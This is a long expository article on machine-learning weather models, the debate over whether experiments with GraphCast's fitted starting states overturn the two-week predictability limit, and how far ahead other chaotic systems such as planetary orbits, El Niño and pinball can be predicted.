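AIFS produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). Kocsis and Baran say it is ten times faster than the physics-based model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Pinnington gives a much larger ratio, putting the relative resources needed at 0.3 for a machine-learning forecast, 180,000 for a physics-based one and 15 billion for ERA5. By these numbers, a physics-based forecast takes 600,000 times the resources of a machine-learning one. The two comparisons are presumably of different things, but the saving is very large in both.

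ERA5 is by far the largest item. By Pinnington's numbers, producing it took as many resources as 83,000 physics-based forecasts, or 57 years of forecasts at four a day. ECMWF had to produce it only once, and every developer can use the result. The figure excludes the satellites, balloons and stations that supplied the observations. Machine-learning models save resources only on the forecast itself, since ECMWF must still run data assimilation for every new analysis.

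Training takes little computing power by comparison. AIFS trained in about three days, with each copy of the network spread across four GPUs. If all 16 examples in a step ran at once, the training used 64 GPUs, or about 4,600 GPU-hours in total.

Training has also become much more efficient. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, matched GraphCast's accuracy by training a fairly standard network for about six hours on 32 GPUs. GraphCast took four weeks on 32 chips of a comparable generation, about 110 times as long. They estimate that GraphCast's training took close to 10^21 arithmetic operations and theirs 6 × 10^19, a 17-fold reduction. The rest of the reduction in training time came from using calculations that suit the chips better. But the final training run is only part of the computing that research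 requires. The experiments behind *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* alone took more than 430,000 GPU-hours.

### Do larger networks and more computing help?

In language models, the error falls by a predictable factor each time developers multiply the computing used in training. Two studies in 2026 looked for the same pattern in weather models.

*Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* trained five model designs on ERA5 and measured the squared error of their six-hour forecasts. The error fell as a power of the number of examples the network had processed. For Aurora, a Microsoft model, the exponent was 0.51, so ten times as many examples cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and the root-mean-square error by a factor of 1.8. For the weakest of the five, the exponent was 0.34, so the same increase cut these errors by factors of 2.2 and 1.5. With a fixed amount of computing, training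 for longer usually reduced the error more than using a larger network.

We cannot tell from these factors how many more years of weather records would be worth having, because the count includes every example processed, not just the length of the record. According to Subramanian and colleagues, training also stopped before the networks had gone through the whole record once, so the study could not show what happens when new examples run out.

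Subramanian and colleagues trained networks with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters on hourly ERA5 data for 1979–2016, about 333,000 states of the atmosphere. The error fell steadily as they used more computing, up to 6 × 10^19 operations. With ten times as much computing, it was best to make the network 3.8 times larger and train it on 2.7 times as many examples. Forecasts up to ten days ahead also improved.

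They then used the trend to predict the error of two larger training runs, and both fell short:

| Computing, compared with the largest run in the trend | Parameters | Passes through the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 385 million | About 6 | Error above the prediction |
| 37.5 times | 1.24 billion | About 14 | Error above the prediction |

The most likely cause is overfitting. After many passes through the record, a large network increasingly reproduces details specific to those years, which do not help it forecast other years. The usual methods of reducing overfitting narrowed the gap in error between old and new data but did not lower the error to the predicted level.

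Physics-based modellers face a different limit, because they can use more computing power to run a finer grid, whereas a developer who trains only on reanalysis soon runs out of past weather. The record grows by only one year at a time, and ERA5 is less accurate for the decades before 1979. Finer reanalyses would add detail, and better network designs may learn more from the same years, so the result applies to this type of network and this dataset.

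More varied and more recent data have helped so far. Moldovan and colleagues attribute most of the first operational AIFS's 4–6% improvement in variables other than rain to more training data, especially more recent analyses.

Both scaling studies also start their forecasts from ERA5 and check them against it. A larger network can reduce the errors the model adds, but it cannot remove errors in the analysis from which a real forecast starts.

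### Forecasts directly from observations

Some researchers want to do without the physics-based analysis. ECMWF's GraphDOP learns from past observations to predict later ones, with no reanalysis in between. It takes in recent satellite readings and other measurements and can then predict temperature or wind at any point, including places where nobody measured them. Pinnington shows that it can fill gaps in wind observations from the relationship between wind and satellite readings. In another test, it predicted how a satellite's microwave readings would change as sea ice formed quickly, although its training data contained no direct record of sea ice.

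This approach could make forecasts available sooner and use satellite data that are hard to assimilate. GraphDOP's errors fell over several versions in 2025, and by 2026 ECMWF had a prototype running in real time. But ECMWF says such independent systems are not yet proven in daily service, and it considers its physics-based assimilation critical for training and starting its machine-learning forecasts.

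*HealDA* (2026) keeps the analysis but produces it with a neural network, then uses it to start a separate machine-learning forecast model. The paper stresses how much errors in this starting state affect forecasts made entirely by machine learning. Replacing the forecast model has proved easier than replacing data assimilation.

### A decade of progress in three years

ECMWF equates the gain from AIFS with about ten years of research and development. Forecasts have historically improved by about a day per decade, so this estimate is right for the forecasts that gained a full day but too high for those that gained a third of a day. In both cases, machine learning produced the gain much faster and with much less additional computing than earlier improvements of the same size.

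AIFS starts from the same analysis as the physics-based model and uses a coarser grid, so neither better observations nor finer resolution can explain its lead. The physics-based model must have been adding errors that training on past weather could reduce. Forecasters were therefore not getting all the useful information out of the observations they already had, as was also true in the 1950s and 1960s.

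It is unclear whether such gains will continue at this pace. ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS and similar models had become slightly less skilful over the latest year, though this may only reflect less predictable weather. Version 2 of AIFS brought large gains in the stratosphere, where the single forecast gained three days over version 1, but AIFS had been weak there. A better analysis can still improve AIFS if ECMWF retrains the model.

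Even a full extra day leaves forecasts well short of the limit of roughly two weeks.

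## Do machine-learning experiments show that the two-week limit is wrong?

Machine-learning experiments have not so far shown that the two-week limit is wrong. Two researchers found starting states from which the machine-learning model GraphCast follows the real weather for about four weeks, twice the usual limit. But they chose each starting state using the weather that came afterwards, so these runs are not forecasts. An imperfect model could follow past weather for that long even if nobody could forecast the atmosphere beyond two weeks. GraphCast and similar models also do not realistically reproduce the rapid growth of small errors that sets the limit in physics-based models.

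### Fitting a run to weather that has already happened

Because every step in a neural network is a simple calculation, a computer can work backwards from a forecast's error and find how a small change in any starting value would alter it. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used this to adjust GraphCast's starting states. They took a version with a grid spacing of one degree, whose training data ended in 2015, and ran it from 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. For each one, the computer did the following:

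1. It ran GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 reanalysis.
2. It compared the run with ERA5 every six hours and calculated a weighted average of the squared errors.
3. It changed all the starting values slightly in the direction that reduced this average, a method called gradient descent.
4. It repeated this up to 100 times, then made the run three days longer and continued from the improved starting state.

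GraphCast starts from two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, which together contain roughly ten million numbers. A 32-day run contains about 60 times as many, so the researchers could not store the whole correct forecast in the starting states, and GraphCast still had to produce weeks of realistic weather from them.

Vonich and Hakim fitted the first 14 days for all 732 starting times. Ten days into these runs, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in ordinary GraphCast runs from ERA5, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. The average reduction corresponds to a root-mean-square error about 63% lower.

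They also fitted 32-day runs, the longest their graphics processor's memory allowed, for 61 of the starting times. On day 15, these runs were about as accurate as an ordinary run on day 5. The anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height stayed above the 0.6 threshold until day 27.5 and remained statistically significant until day 33. Because the grid is coarse, these results apply only to large weather systems.

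Blurring does not explain the improvement. Vonich and Hakim found that the fitted runs missed much less of the real pattern, and that for most variables the strength of their weather features stayed close to that in ERA5. The result also does not depend on checking GraphCast against the reanalysis it was trained on. In 12 test cases that used NASA's MERRA-2 reanalysis as both starting point and target, error fell by the same amount or slightly more.

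When the runs fitted to 14 days of weather continued past day 14, their error grew about as fast as it had earlier in the ordinary runs, and their advantage had disappeared by about day 30. This gives no sign that the method extends forecasts into weather it has not been fitted to. It is not a clean test of the limit, however, because by day 14 the fitted runs already had errors like those of an ordinary forecast several days old.

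### Does one good starting state make the weather predictable?

Twin experiments put the limit at the time when the two runs no longer have anything in common. By that definition, a forecast can be good at a given lead time only if every starting state close to the truth leads to roughly the right weather. Vonich and Hakim instead define the limit as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. By their definition, one good starting state is enough, even if all nearby states lead to bad forecasts.

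In GraphCast, the surrounding states do lead to bad forecasts. Vonich and Hakim ran pairs of forecasts from 20 dates in 2020, with starting heights that differed randomly by about a quarter of the typical error in ECMWF's analysis. The differences shrank at first, but from day 3 they doubled about once a day until the two forecasts had nothing in common.

If errors double every day and an ordinary forecast is useful for 10 days, extending it to 27.5 days requires a starting error 2^17.5, or about 185,000, times smaller. A starting error of 10 m in 500 hPa height would have to shrink to less than a tenth of a millimetre everywhere on Earth.

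This sensitivity is also consistent with the researchers' experience with numerical precision. They stopped the first set of fits at 14 days because longer ones needed finer adjustments than single-precision arithmetic allows. For the 32-day fits they used double precision, which stores about 16 significant digits instead of 7. Near 5,500 m, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about half a millimetre apart. If a difference that small doubled every day, it would reach 8 m in 14 days and exceed 100 m by day 18.

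Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors really ruined the large-scale flow within two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast of the real weather after that. They found states that did in every case, so they think the large-scale flow is probably predictable in principle for at least 30 days, and that small-scale errors affect it only weakly. They don't claim that anyone could find such states in time to make a forecast. On their view, the lack of rapid small-scale error growth in machine-learning models may be realistic.

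### How a wrong starting state can keep a model on track

The weak point in this argument is that an imperfect model can sometimes follow a real system closely if it starts from a slightly wrong state, because the starting error cancels the errors the model makes later. Mathematicians call this shadowing.

Suppose that errors double every day and that the model also adds an error of 1 m a day. Then

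tomorrow's error = 2 × today's error + 1

The table shows the error in metres from three starting states:

| Day | True starting state | Starting state 1 m too low | Starting state 0.99 m too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.99 |
| 5 | 31 | −1 | −0.68 |
| 10 | 1,023 | −1 | 9.24 |

Starting from the true state gives a terrible forecast. Starting 1 m too low keeps the error at −1 m indefinitely, because each day the error doubles to −2 m and the model's own mistake adds 1 m. But missing that lower starting state by only a centimetre produces an error of more than 9 m by day 10.

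Shadowing can occur even when the system is unpredictable. Suppose that small-scale weather, which the model leaves out, pushes the large-scale flow up or down by 1 m each day, as randomly as a coin toss. Nobody could forecast this system far ahead. Even a run from the true starting state would typically be wrong by about 590 m after ten days. But someone who learned the results of all the tosses afterwards could choose this starting error:

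starting error = −(k₁/2 + k₂/4 + k₃/8 + ...)

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are the changes, each +1 or −1 m, that the pushes make to the forecast error on successive days. Neither this starting error nor the error on any later day is ever larger than 1 m. The special starting state works because it depends on tosses that have not yet happened.

The fitted GraphCast runs might work in the same way. Each starting state could contain small adjustments that cancel the effects of later thunderstorms and other unpredictable events. The atmosphere has far more variables than this example, and such a run may be able to follow the weather only for a limited time that depends on the model's quality. Following the weather for four weeks is therefore a sign that GraphCast represents the large-scale flow well, but it's weak evidence about the atmosphere's own limit.

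### Better analyses or corrections for GraphCast's errors?

If the fitted states were simply closer to the true atmosphere, they should also improve forecasts by other models. Vonich and Hakim tested this by starting Pangu-Weather, which has a different design, from all 732 fitted states. At day 4 its squared error fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts became worse. They conclude that the adjustments partly correct the analysis and partly compensate for GraphCast's errors.

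The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather. The model accepts only one of the two fitted states and doesn't use vertical velocity or precipitation, so it received less than half of the adjusted information. The researchers also had to interpolate the states to a finer grid, which adds errors. On the other hand, both models were trained on ERA5 and may share some faults, so even the 21% may not come entirely from better analyses.

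The larger sample overturned what an earlier study by the same researchers had suggested, that model error hardly mattered. That study covered a single case, the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, in which Pangu-Weather gained about as much as GraphCast at ten days.

Some of the adjustments probably correct a fault in ERA5. On average, the adjustments strengthen the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But when Vonich and Hakim added only the average adjustment to every starting state, the error fell by just 1–2%. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date. For temperature and wind, these had little in common with the adjustments for a few days later.

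We can't tell from the size of the adjustments whether they were real corrections or shifts that produced shadowing. They typically varied by about 5 m for 500 hPa height and 0.3 °C for 850 hPa temperature, which is comparable to the normal error of an analysis. A real correction would be about this large, but a shift that produces shadowing could be too. In the coin-toss example, the shift was no larger than a single day's push.

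### Could the starting states be tricking the network?

Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing a few pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They find these adversarial inputs with much the same gradient calculations that Vonich and Hakim used. The fitted states might therefore depend on a peculiarity of GraphCast that has nothing to do with the atmosphere.

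Vonich and Hakim give several reasons to doubt that their method exploits the network as an adversarial attack would. Their weakest is that an attack tries to increase a network's error, whereas their method reduces it. Attackers can also reduce the error relative to a wrong answer of their choice. Vonich and Hakim also found that the error settled at a similar minimum for every date, and that ten times as many repetitions hardly lowered it further. This shows that the method converges reliably, but a method that exploits the network could also do so.

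A stronger reply is that a 14-day run has to match 56 successive maps of the whole atmosphere, which is much harder than changing a classifier's single label. Another reply is that the average adjustment has a physically sensible pattern, although that pattern accounts for very little of the improvement. The test with Pangu-Weather doesn't fully rule out that the adjustments are adversarial inputs, since these sometimes work on several networks.

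These tests make a crude trick seem unlikely, but none of them rules out shadowing, which requires only realistic dynamics and a starting state chosen in hindsight.

### Do neural weather models have a butterfly effect?

GraphCast's behaviour would be better evidence about the atmosphere if the model also reproduced how very small errors grow. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig compared six machine-learning models with ICON, a German physics-based model. Tiny differences in ICON grow fastest in areas of rain and reach the largest scales after about two weeks, much as they did in the experiments with ECMWF's 9 km model.

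They had first tested Pangu-Weather alone, in 2023, with starting states that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis. The differences grew extremely fast in ICON during the first hours, but in Pangu-Weather they grew nearly as slowly as differences a thousand times larger. After three days, the differences in Pangu-Weather had about a hundred-thousandth as much kinetic energy as those in ICON. Taken at face value, the Pangu-Weather result would imply that better starting states could extend forecasts without limit.

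The later study used equally small differences and a wider range of models. In ICON with a 2.5 km grid, the kinetic energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, so the differences in wind grew about 300-fold. The other models behaved as follows:

| Model | Early growth of tiny differences |
|---|---|
| ICON, coarser grids (20–80 km) | Fast, mainly in areas of rain |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | No fast growth |
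| FourCastNet 2 and NeuralGCM | Faster growth on a graphics processor, none on an ordinary processor |
| GraphCast | Fast on both, but the differences were about five times smaller on an ordinary processor |
| GenCast | Weak acceleration on a graphics processor |

A real atmospheric process can't depend on the type of computer chip. In the models with faster growth, the early differences also looked like evenly scattered noise and were not concentrated where it was raining. Selz and Craig therefore attribute this early growth to rounding and similar numerical errors. From about the second day, differences grew at similar rates in all the models, which helps explain how models without a realistic butterfly effect can still produce good forecasts.

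Selz and Craig think the training data is the likely cause of the missing growth. The machine-learning models learn from analyses, which contain errors much larger than the differences in these experiments, so the models have no examples of how such tiny differences grow. A coarse grid alone does not explain the missing growth. With an 80 km grid, ICON was about as smooth as most of the machine-learning models, but its tiny differences still grew quickly.

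Vonich and Hakim's twin GraphCast forecasts could not have shown this small-scale growth clearly. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that it dominates only when the starting differences between twins are below about 10% of today's uncertainty in initial conditions. The GraphCast twins started with differences of about 25% of that uncertainty.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four newer models that produce ensembles. For features thousands of kilometres across, the spread of these ensembles grew much as it did in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For features about 400 km across, the differences between members of NeuralGCM's ensemble began with less than a tenth of the energy of those in ECMWF's, and did not catch up as they should have.

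The other three models already had nearly the largest possible differences at that scale when the comparison began. The differences had little room to grow, so the test is weak evidence about the butterfly effect in these models. Chen and colleagues found a separate fault in the three models, which had realistic total energy at each scale but did not move energy from small to large scales as ECMWF's model did. Chen and colleagues used only one start date, 26 June 2021, the same one that Selz and Craig used, so both results need checking in other weather.

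In year-long runs of nine machine-learning models, some produced values that grew without limit, some drifted away from realistic conditions and some stopped reproducing the seasons. The unstable models amplified rapid small-scale variations, while the stable ones removed noise that researchers added to their starting states. The damping that keeps a model stable may therefore also suppress the butterfly effect, in which small disturbances grow into large ones.

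GraphCast becomes unstable in runs longer than about 45 days. Vonich and Hakim saw early signs of this in their runs, where the average error was still rising slowly after day 35. This made it hard to tell from the error alone when skill had ended, so they used the anomaly correlation instead.

### Why a good forecast model might lack it

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the atmosphere does have a butterfly effect, but accurate networks fail to learn it. They tested this explanation on a simple system that Lorenz devised, in which 8 slow variables represent the large-scale flow and 256 fast ones represent small-scale weather. Small errors in the fast variables quickly spread to the slow ones, so the system has a butterfly effect.

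The researchers trained networks of the same design on different amounts of data from this system. A network that learned only from the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Its small errors grew about eight times more slowly than the true system's. A network that learned from all the variables at every time step showed rapid error growth like the butterfly effect, but its forecast errors were about seven times larger.

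Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the first network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapid error growth. In this simple system, an accurate network lacked the true system's butterfly effect. Machine-learning weather models train on similarly incomplete data, since ERA5 leaves out small-scale motion and most models learn from states at least six hours apart. The missing error growth in GraphCast is therefore poor evidence that small-scale errors hardly matter in the atmosphere.

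Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1 hour, small differences began to grow much faster, and the useful range of forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This evidence is weaker because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which adds some error, and it produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. They do not claim that the rapid growth of differences in this version is the real butterfly effect.

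A neural network trained to predict past weather from present weather stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a matching forecast model. A physics-based model can't do this. Friction and mixing smooth out small features as time runs forwards, so running the equations backwards makes tiny errors grow very quickly. The networks therefore seem to represent a smoother system than the real atmosphere, with less of the small-scale motion that causes rapid error growth.

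However, our knowledge of how tiny errors grow comes largely from physics-based models, which have faults of their own. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that a network isn't necessarily wrong just because it disagrees with those models. Vonich and Hakim could still be right that small scales affect large ones less than the models suggest, but their fitted runs don't establish it.

### Which experiment would decide the matter?

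Vonich and Hakim suggest starting physics-based models from their fitted states. If those models then forecast the weather much further ahead, the states must be closer to the truth, and the case for a longer limit would be much stronger. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the states might be wrong or the models' own errors might hide the benefit.

Researchers could test whether the method has practical value by fitting only to past weather. They would adjust a starting state from two weeks ago until the model run matches everything up to today, then let the run continue into the future. If the forecasts stayed useful well beyond two weeks ahead, on many dates, that would be direct evidence that the limit is wrong. If they failed, the cause might be imperfect data or an imperfect model, so the intrinsic limit could still be longer than two weeks.

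The most informative test would replace the real atmosphere with a simulated one whose limit researchers can measure. They would first run a detailed physics-based model for a long period and use twins to find how far ahead its weather is predictable, perhaps 17 days. Then they would train a network like GraphCast on a coarse version of that model's output. Finally, they would fit the network's starting states to the simulated weather, as Vonich and Hakim fitted GraphCast's to the real weather.

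If the fitted runs followed the simulated weather for 30 days, that would show that such runs can exist well beyond the limit, and the GraphCast result would not be evidence against the two-week estimate. If they consistently failed soon after day 17, GraphCast's success with real weather would be strong evidence that the atmosphere is more predictable than the physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues already have most of what a small version of this test needs. They trained networks on output from PlaSim, a simplified global climate model, and twins in PlaSim itself do show the butterfly effect.

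## How far ahead can other chaotic systems be predicted?

Astronomers can compute the orbits of the inner planets tens of millions of years ahead. El Niño is predictable for perhaps one to two years, and the path of a frictionless pinball for about a second. Small errors grow in all three systems, so chaos alone does not determine how far ahead a system can be predicted. The range also depends on the Lyapunov time (how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7), how precisely the starting state can be measured, and whether errors in small features spread quickly to large ones. Neural networks have predicted simple simulated chaotic systems for 14 Lyapunov times on average, but they were trained on noise-free data, and the systems had only a few variables.

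### The inner planets

The astronomer Jacques Laskar showed in 1989 that the orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars are chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. According to Laskar's *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012), astronomers can compute precise orbits for a few tens of millions of years, but prediction becomes practically impossible beyond 100 million. The Lyapunov time depends on the path the planets take. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) gives a most common value of 3.7 million years and an average of 4.3 million.

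With the average value, an error grows tenfold about every 10 million years. An error of 10 m in a planet's position would grow to about 130 million km after 100 million years, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Cutting the starting error a thousandfold would add about 30 million years to the forecast, and a second thousandfold cut would add another 30 million. In a weather forecast, errors from thunderstorms would cancel the gain from the second cut, but the planets have no equivalent of thunderstorms.

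The chaos in the planets' orbits does not seem to come from the way computers calculate them. *Surfing on the Edge* (2007) describes simulations of eight planets with time steps from half a day to eight days. From the starting positions used, the outer planets moved regularly for 200 million years, but the inner planets became chaotic in every run. Information about the inner planets' positions disappeared within about 20 to 50 million years.

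Probabilities remain useful for much longer, as they do in weather forecasting. Mercury's orbit could become so elongated that planets collide or leave the solar system. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) puts the chance of this at about 1% over the next 5 billion years, or roughly 1,000 Lyapunov times. Nobody can predict Mercury's position that far ahead, but it will very probably still be orbiting the Sun.

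### El Niño

Forecasters usually measure El Niño by the Niño 3.4 index, which is how far the average sea-surface temperature in part of the central tropical Pacific is from normal. The upper ocean stores heat for months, so this index is much more predictable than the weather above it. Even so, *Distillation of CNN Ensemble Results for Enhanced Long-Term Prediction* (2025) reports that most operational forecasts lose skill sharply beyond 12 months.

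Recent machine-learning models seem to do better. *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) describes a model whose forecasts kept a correlation above 0.5 with the observed index for 16 months in one test and 20 in another. The model trains in seconds on an ordinary processor because an echo state network keeps most of its connections at fixed random values and trains only the final step. *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) reports correlations above 0.5 for up to 26 months in tests covering 1980 to 2021.

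Two years is probably an optimistic estimate of the useful range. A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the index, and weather forecasters require a correlation of 0.6. Four decades contain only about a dozen El Niños, so a few well-predicted events can raise the score considerably. The diffusion model was less skilful after 2000 and had trouble with the extreme El Niño of 1997–98. It predicted that El Niño better once it had sea temperatures from March to August 1997, when the event was already under way.

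Small-scale weather also limits El Niño forecasts. Bursts of westerly wind over the western Pacific can strengthen a developing El Niño, and nobody can predict a particular burst several months ahead. The ocean averages out much of this random forcing, which is one reason the index stays predictable for much longer than the wind.

### A pinball table

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses a simplified pinball table to argue that chaos limits what any intelligence could predict. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. The ball moves without friction and loses no energy when it bounces.

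Suppose the ball could take either of two parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. The disk is curved, so the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. For a nearly head-on hit these angles differ by d/R, and the bounce doubles the difference. The paths therefore leave the disk at an angle of 2d/R to each other. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the distance between them is about

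L × 2d/R = 5d

Each bounce thus multiplies the errors in position and angle by about five, and glancing hits multiply them by more.

A starting error the width of an atom, about 10^(−10) m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball may miss the next disk. After another bounce or two, the uncertainty spans the whole table.

An atom's width is a sensible practical limit on how precisely the ball can be aimed, because the surfaces of the ball and the disks are made of vibrating atoms. Heninger attributes this limit to quantum mechanics, but the quantum limit for such a heavy object is much smaller. Fixing a ball's position more precisely makes its sideways speed less certain. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) calculated the best compromise for 160 g billiard balls that travel 1 m between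 collisions at 1 m/s. The remaining uncertainty is about 5 × 10^(−17) m, or a two-millionth of an atom's width.

On Heninger's table, an error that small would take 21 bounces to reach 2.4 cm. Aiming two million times more precisely would therefore add only nine bounces. Quantum uncertainty would grow to the size of the table after about 23 bounces, and an atom-sized error after 13 or 14.

Other layouts amplify errors faster. In Albrecht and Phillips's billiards game, each collision multiplies the error by about 70, and after 8 collisions quantum uncertainty affects which balls collide next. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) starts a similar calculation from an error of one Planck length, about 10^(−35) m, and gets complete uncertainty after 16 collisions. Albrecht and Phillips find that for the molecules in air, quantum uncertainty dominates within a single collision. If they are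 right, measuring every molecule in the atmosphere would not remove the thermal noise that turbulence amplifies.

### Comparing the horizons

The table compares these systems with the weather. The pinball moves at 1 m/s and starts with an atom-sized error.

| System | Lyapunov time | Useful range | Gain from a starting error 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large weather systems | 2–3.5 days | 8–10 days | Perhaps 3–7 days |
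| Inner planets | 4–5 million years | Tens of millions of years | About 30 million years |
| Pinball | 0.03 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| El Niño | – | 1–2 years | Unknown |

The ranges are much more alike when measured in Lyapunov times. Weather forecasts are useful for about 2 to 5 Lyapunov times, the pinball is predictable for 19, and the outer limit for the planets is about 20. Planetary forecasts reach billions of times further ahead than weather forecasts mainly because errors in them grow so slowly.

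The last column shows the effect of small-scale motion. If errors in the weather always doubled every 2.4 days, cutting the initial error a thousandfold would add 24 days to a forecast, but the experiments with global models suggest a gain of about a week at most.

### Learning chaos from data

Astronomers know the equations for the planets, but scientists studying other systems often have only a record of past behavior. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) tested how well 24 forecasting methods learn from such records, using 135 simulated chaotic systems that included the three-equation system Lorenz published in 1963. Each method received about 1,000 data points covering ten typical cycles of a system, but not the system's equations. It then had to continue the record by itself for up to 50 cycles.

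Large general-purpose networks did best. One of them, NBEATS, predicted one system about 22 Lyapunov times ahead, and the best models averaged 14, give or take 2, across all the systems. Gilpin compares this with about 5 before large machine-learning models were widely used, and with a target of about 1 in a 1991 forecasting competition.

A forecast can last 14 Lyapunov times only if its early errors are about a million times smaller than the largest tolerable error, since e^14 is about 1.2 million. For 22 Lyapunov times, they must be about 3.6 billion times smaller. Noise-free simulated data, computed to many decimal places, make such small errors possible, but no weather station measures temperature to a millionth of its normal variation.

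Gilpin's scoring method also lengthens the range. A forecast counted as valid while its average percentage error was below 50. On his scale, predicting 6 when the true value is 10 gives an error of exactly 50. The average also includes the accurate early part of the forecast, which can hide later errors.

More data improved every method, though some much more than others. Methods with built-in assumptions about physical systems learned quickly from short records, but larger general networks overtook them as the records grew. Longer training tended to go with lower errors, although the correlation was only −0.31. Reservoir computers, such as echo state networks, were competitive despite using about a hundredth of the training time. One type of reservoir computer multiplies past values in pairs. Most of the 135 systems have similar products in their equations, so this type could come close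 to learning the equations themselves.

At long range, the networks' accuracy hardly depended on how quickly errors grew in a system. Gilpin suggests that the networks' own shortcomings, rather than chaos, may still be limiting their forecasts. If so, better networks could predict further ahead, at least with clean data.

### What noise does

Noise makes even these simple systems harder to predict. In *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling*, Gilpin (2021) repeated an earlier test of 16 methods after adding noise equal to 20% of each variable's typical variation. The median error rose for every method, though only slightly for very simple ones, such as always forecasting the average. Large networks remained among the best. When the noise was stronger than the signal, the methods became almost equally poor because the records held little usable information.

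Noise in the measurements limits how far ahead even a perfect model can predict. Such a model stays useful for 4.6 Lyapunov times if the starting error is 1% of the largest error a user can accept, but for only 1.6 if it is 20%. A forecaster can reduce the starting error by combining many past readings, as data assimilation does, but each extra Lyapunov time requires cutting the remaining error by another 63%.

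### Models that forecast systems they have never seen

Since 2024, researchers have also tested pretrained models, which learn from a large collection of records and then forecast a new system from a short sample without further training. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested Chronos, which was trained on about 100 billion observations from other fields. They gave it 512 points from each of the same 135 systems, one variable at a time. Chronos stayed accurate for up to about one Lyapunov time.

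NBEATS did only slightly better, although the researchers trained it separately on each system. It had been among the best models in the earlier test, where forecasts lasted 14 Lyapunov times on average. The two ranges are not directly comparable because the new test used a stricter error limit. But the new test also gave the models fewer data points and left out the other variables, as real observations often do. Zhang and Gilpin found that the specially trained models were more accurate when they were given all the variables.

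The three largest versions of Chronos, with 46 million, 200 million and 710 million parameters, clearly beat the two smaller ones but did not differ significantly from one another. Longer samples also helped, even when they covered 17 Lyapunov times. One reason is that Chronos often finds a stretch of the sample that resembles the latest points and repeats what came next. *Context parroting* (2025) reports that a simple program that only copies in this way beats the pretrained models the paper tested.

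Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a model called Panda only on data from chaotic systems. They combined and altered 129 known systems to make about 20,000 new ones, and tested the model on 9,300 others. Panda was more accurate than the general models, including larger ones. They also kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied the number of systems from about 156 to 20,000. Errors on unseen systems fell as the number of systems rose, so adding new systems helped more than using longer records of the same ones.

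Panda also beat a version of Chronos retrained on chaotic systems when both forecast real recordings of a double pendulum, a crawling worm and electronic circuits. But its longer forecasts eventually drift towards the average. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) found that Panda followed a simulated food chain accurately for several cycles and then failed. Chronos-2, a newer general model, had limited accuracy even in short forecasts.

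*ChaosNexus* (2025) comes closest to a test on the atmosphere. After training on simulated chaos, its model forecast real weather records better than rival networks that had trained on up to 473,000 samples of those records. This suggests that training on simple chaotic systems helps with real data. But the model was compared with other time-series models, so the result does not show that such a model could compete with a weather service's forecasts.

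### Why a few variables make such a difference

Copying from the past works in small systems because they often return close to an earlier state. The number of past states needed to find a match grows roughly as

(1 / allowed mismatch)^dimension

where the dimension measures how many independent ways the system's state can vary in the long run. Gilpin's systems have an average dimension of about 1.8, so a match to within 1% takes about 5,000 past states. With a dimension of 10, it would take 10^20. The atmosphere's dimension is far higher, which is why Lorenz found no close matches in the weather records.

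Machine-learning weather models avoid this problem by learning how conditions in one place affect nearby places over the next few hours. Because the same physical laws apply everywhere, one weather map supplies many thousands of examples. Panda may do something similar, since it could forecast simple models of a flame front and of flow past a cylinder after training only on systems with three variables. But these flows are only weakly turbulent, and Lai and colleagues list their focus on low-dimensional systems as a limitation.

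The average of 14 Lyapunov times would correspond to a weather forecast range of 28 to 49 days. This assumes that starting errors are about a million times smaller than the tolerable error and grow no faster than today's errors. In the atmosphere, errors that small would probably grow faster, because they would begin in clouds and small eddies.

### What the atmosphere shares with other systems

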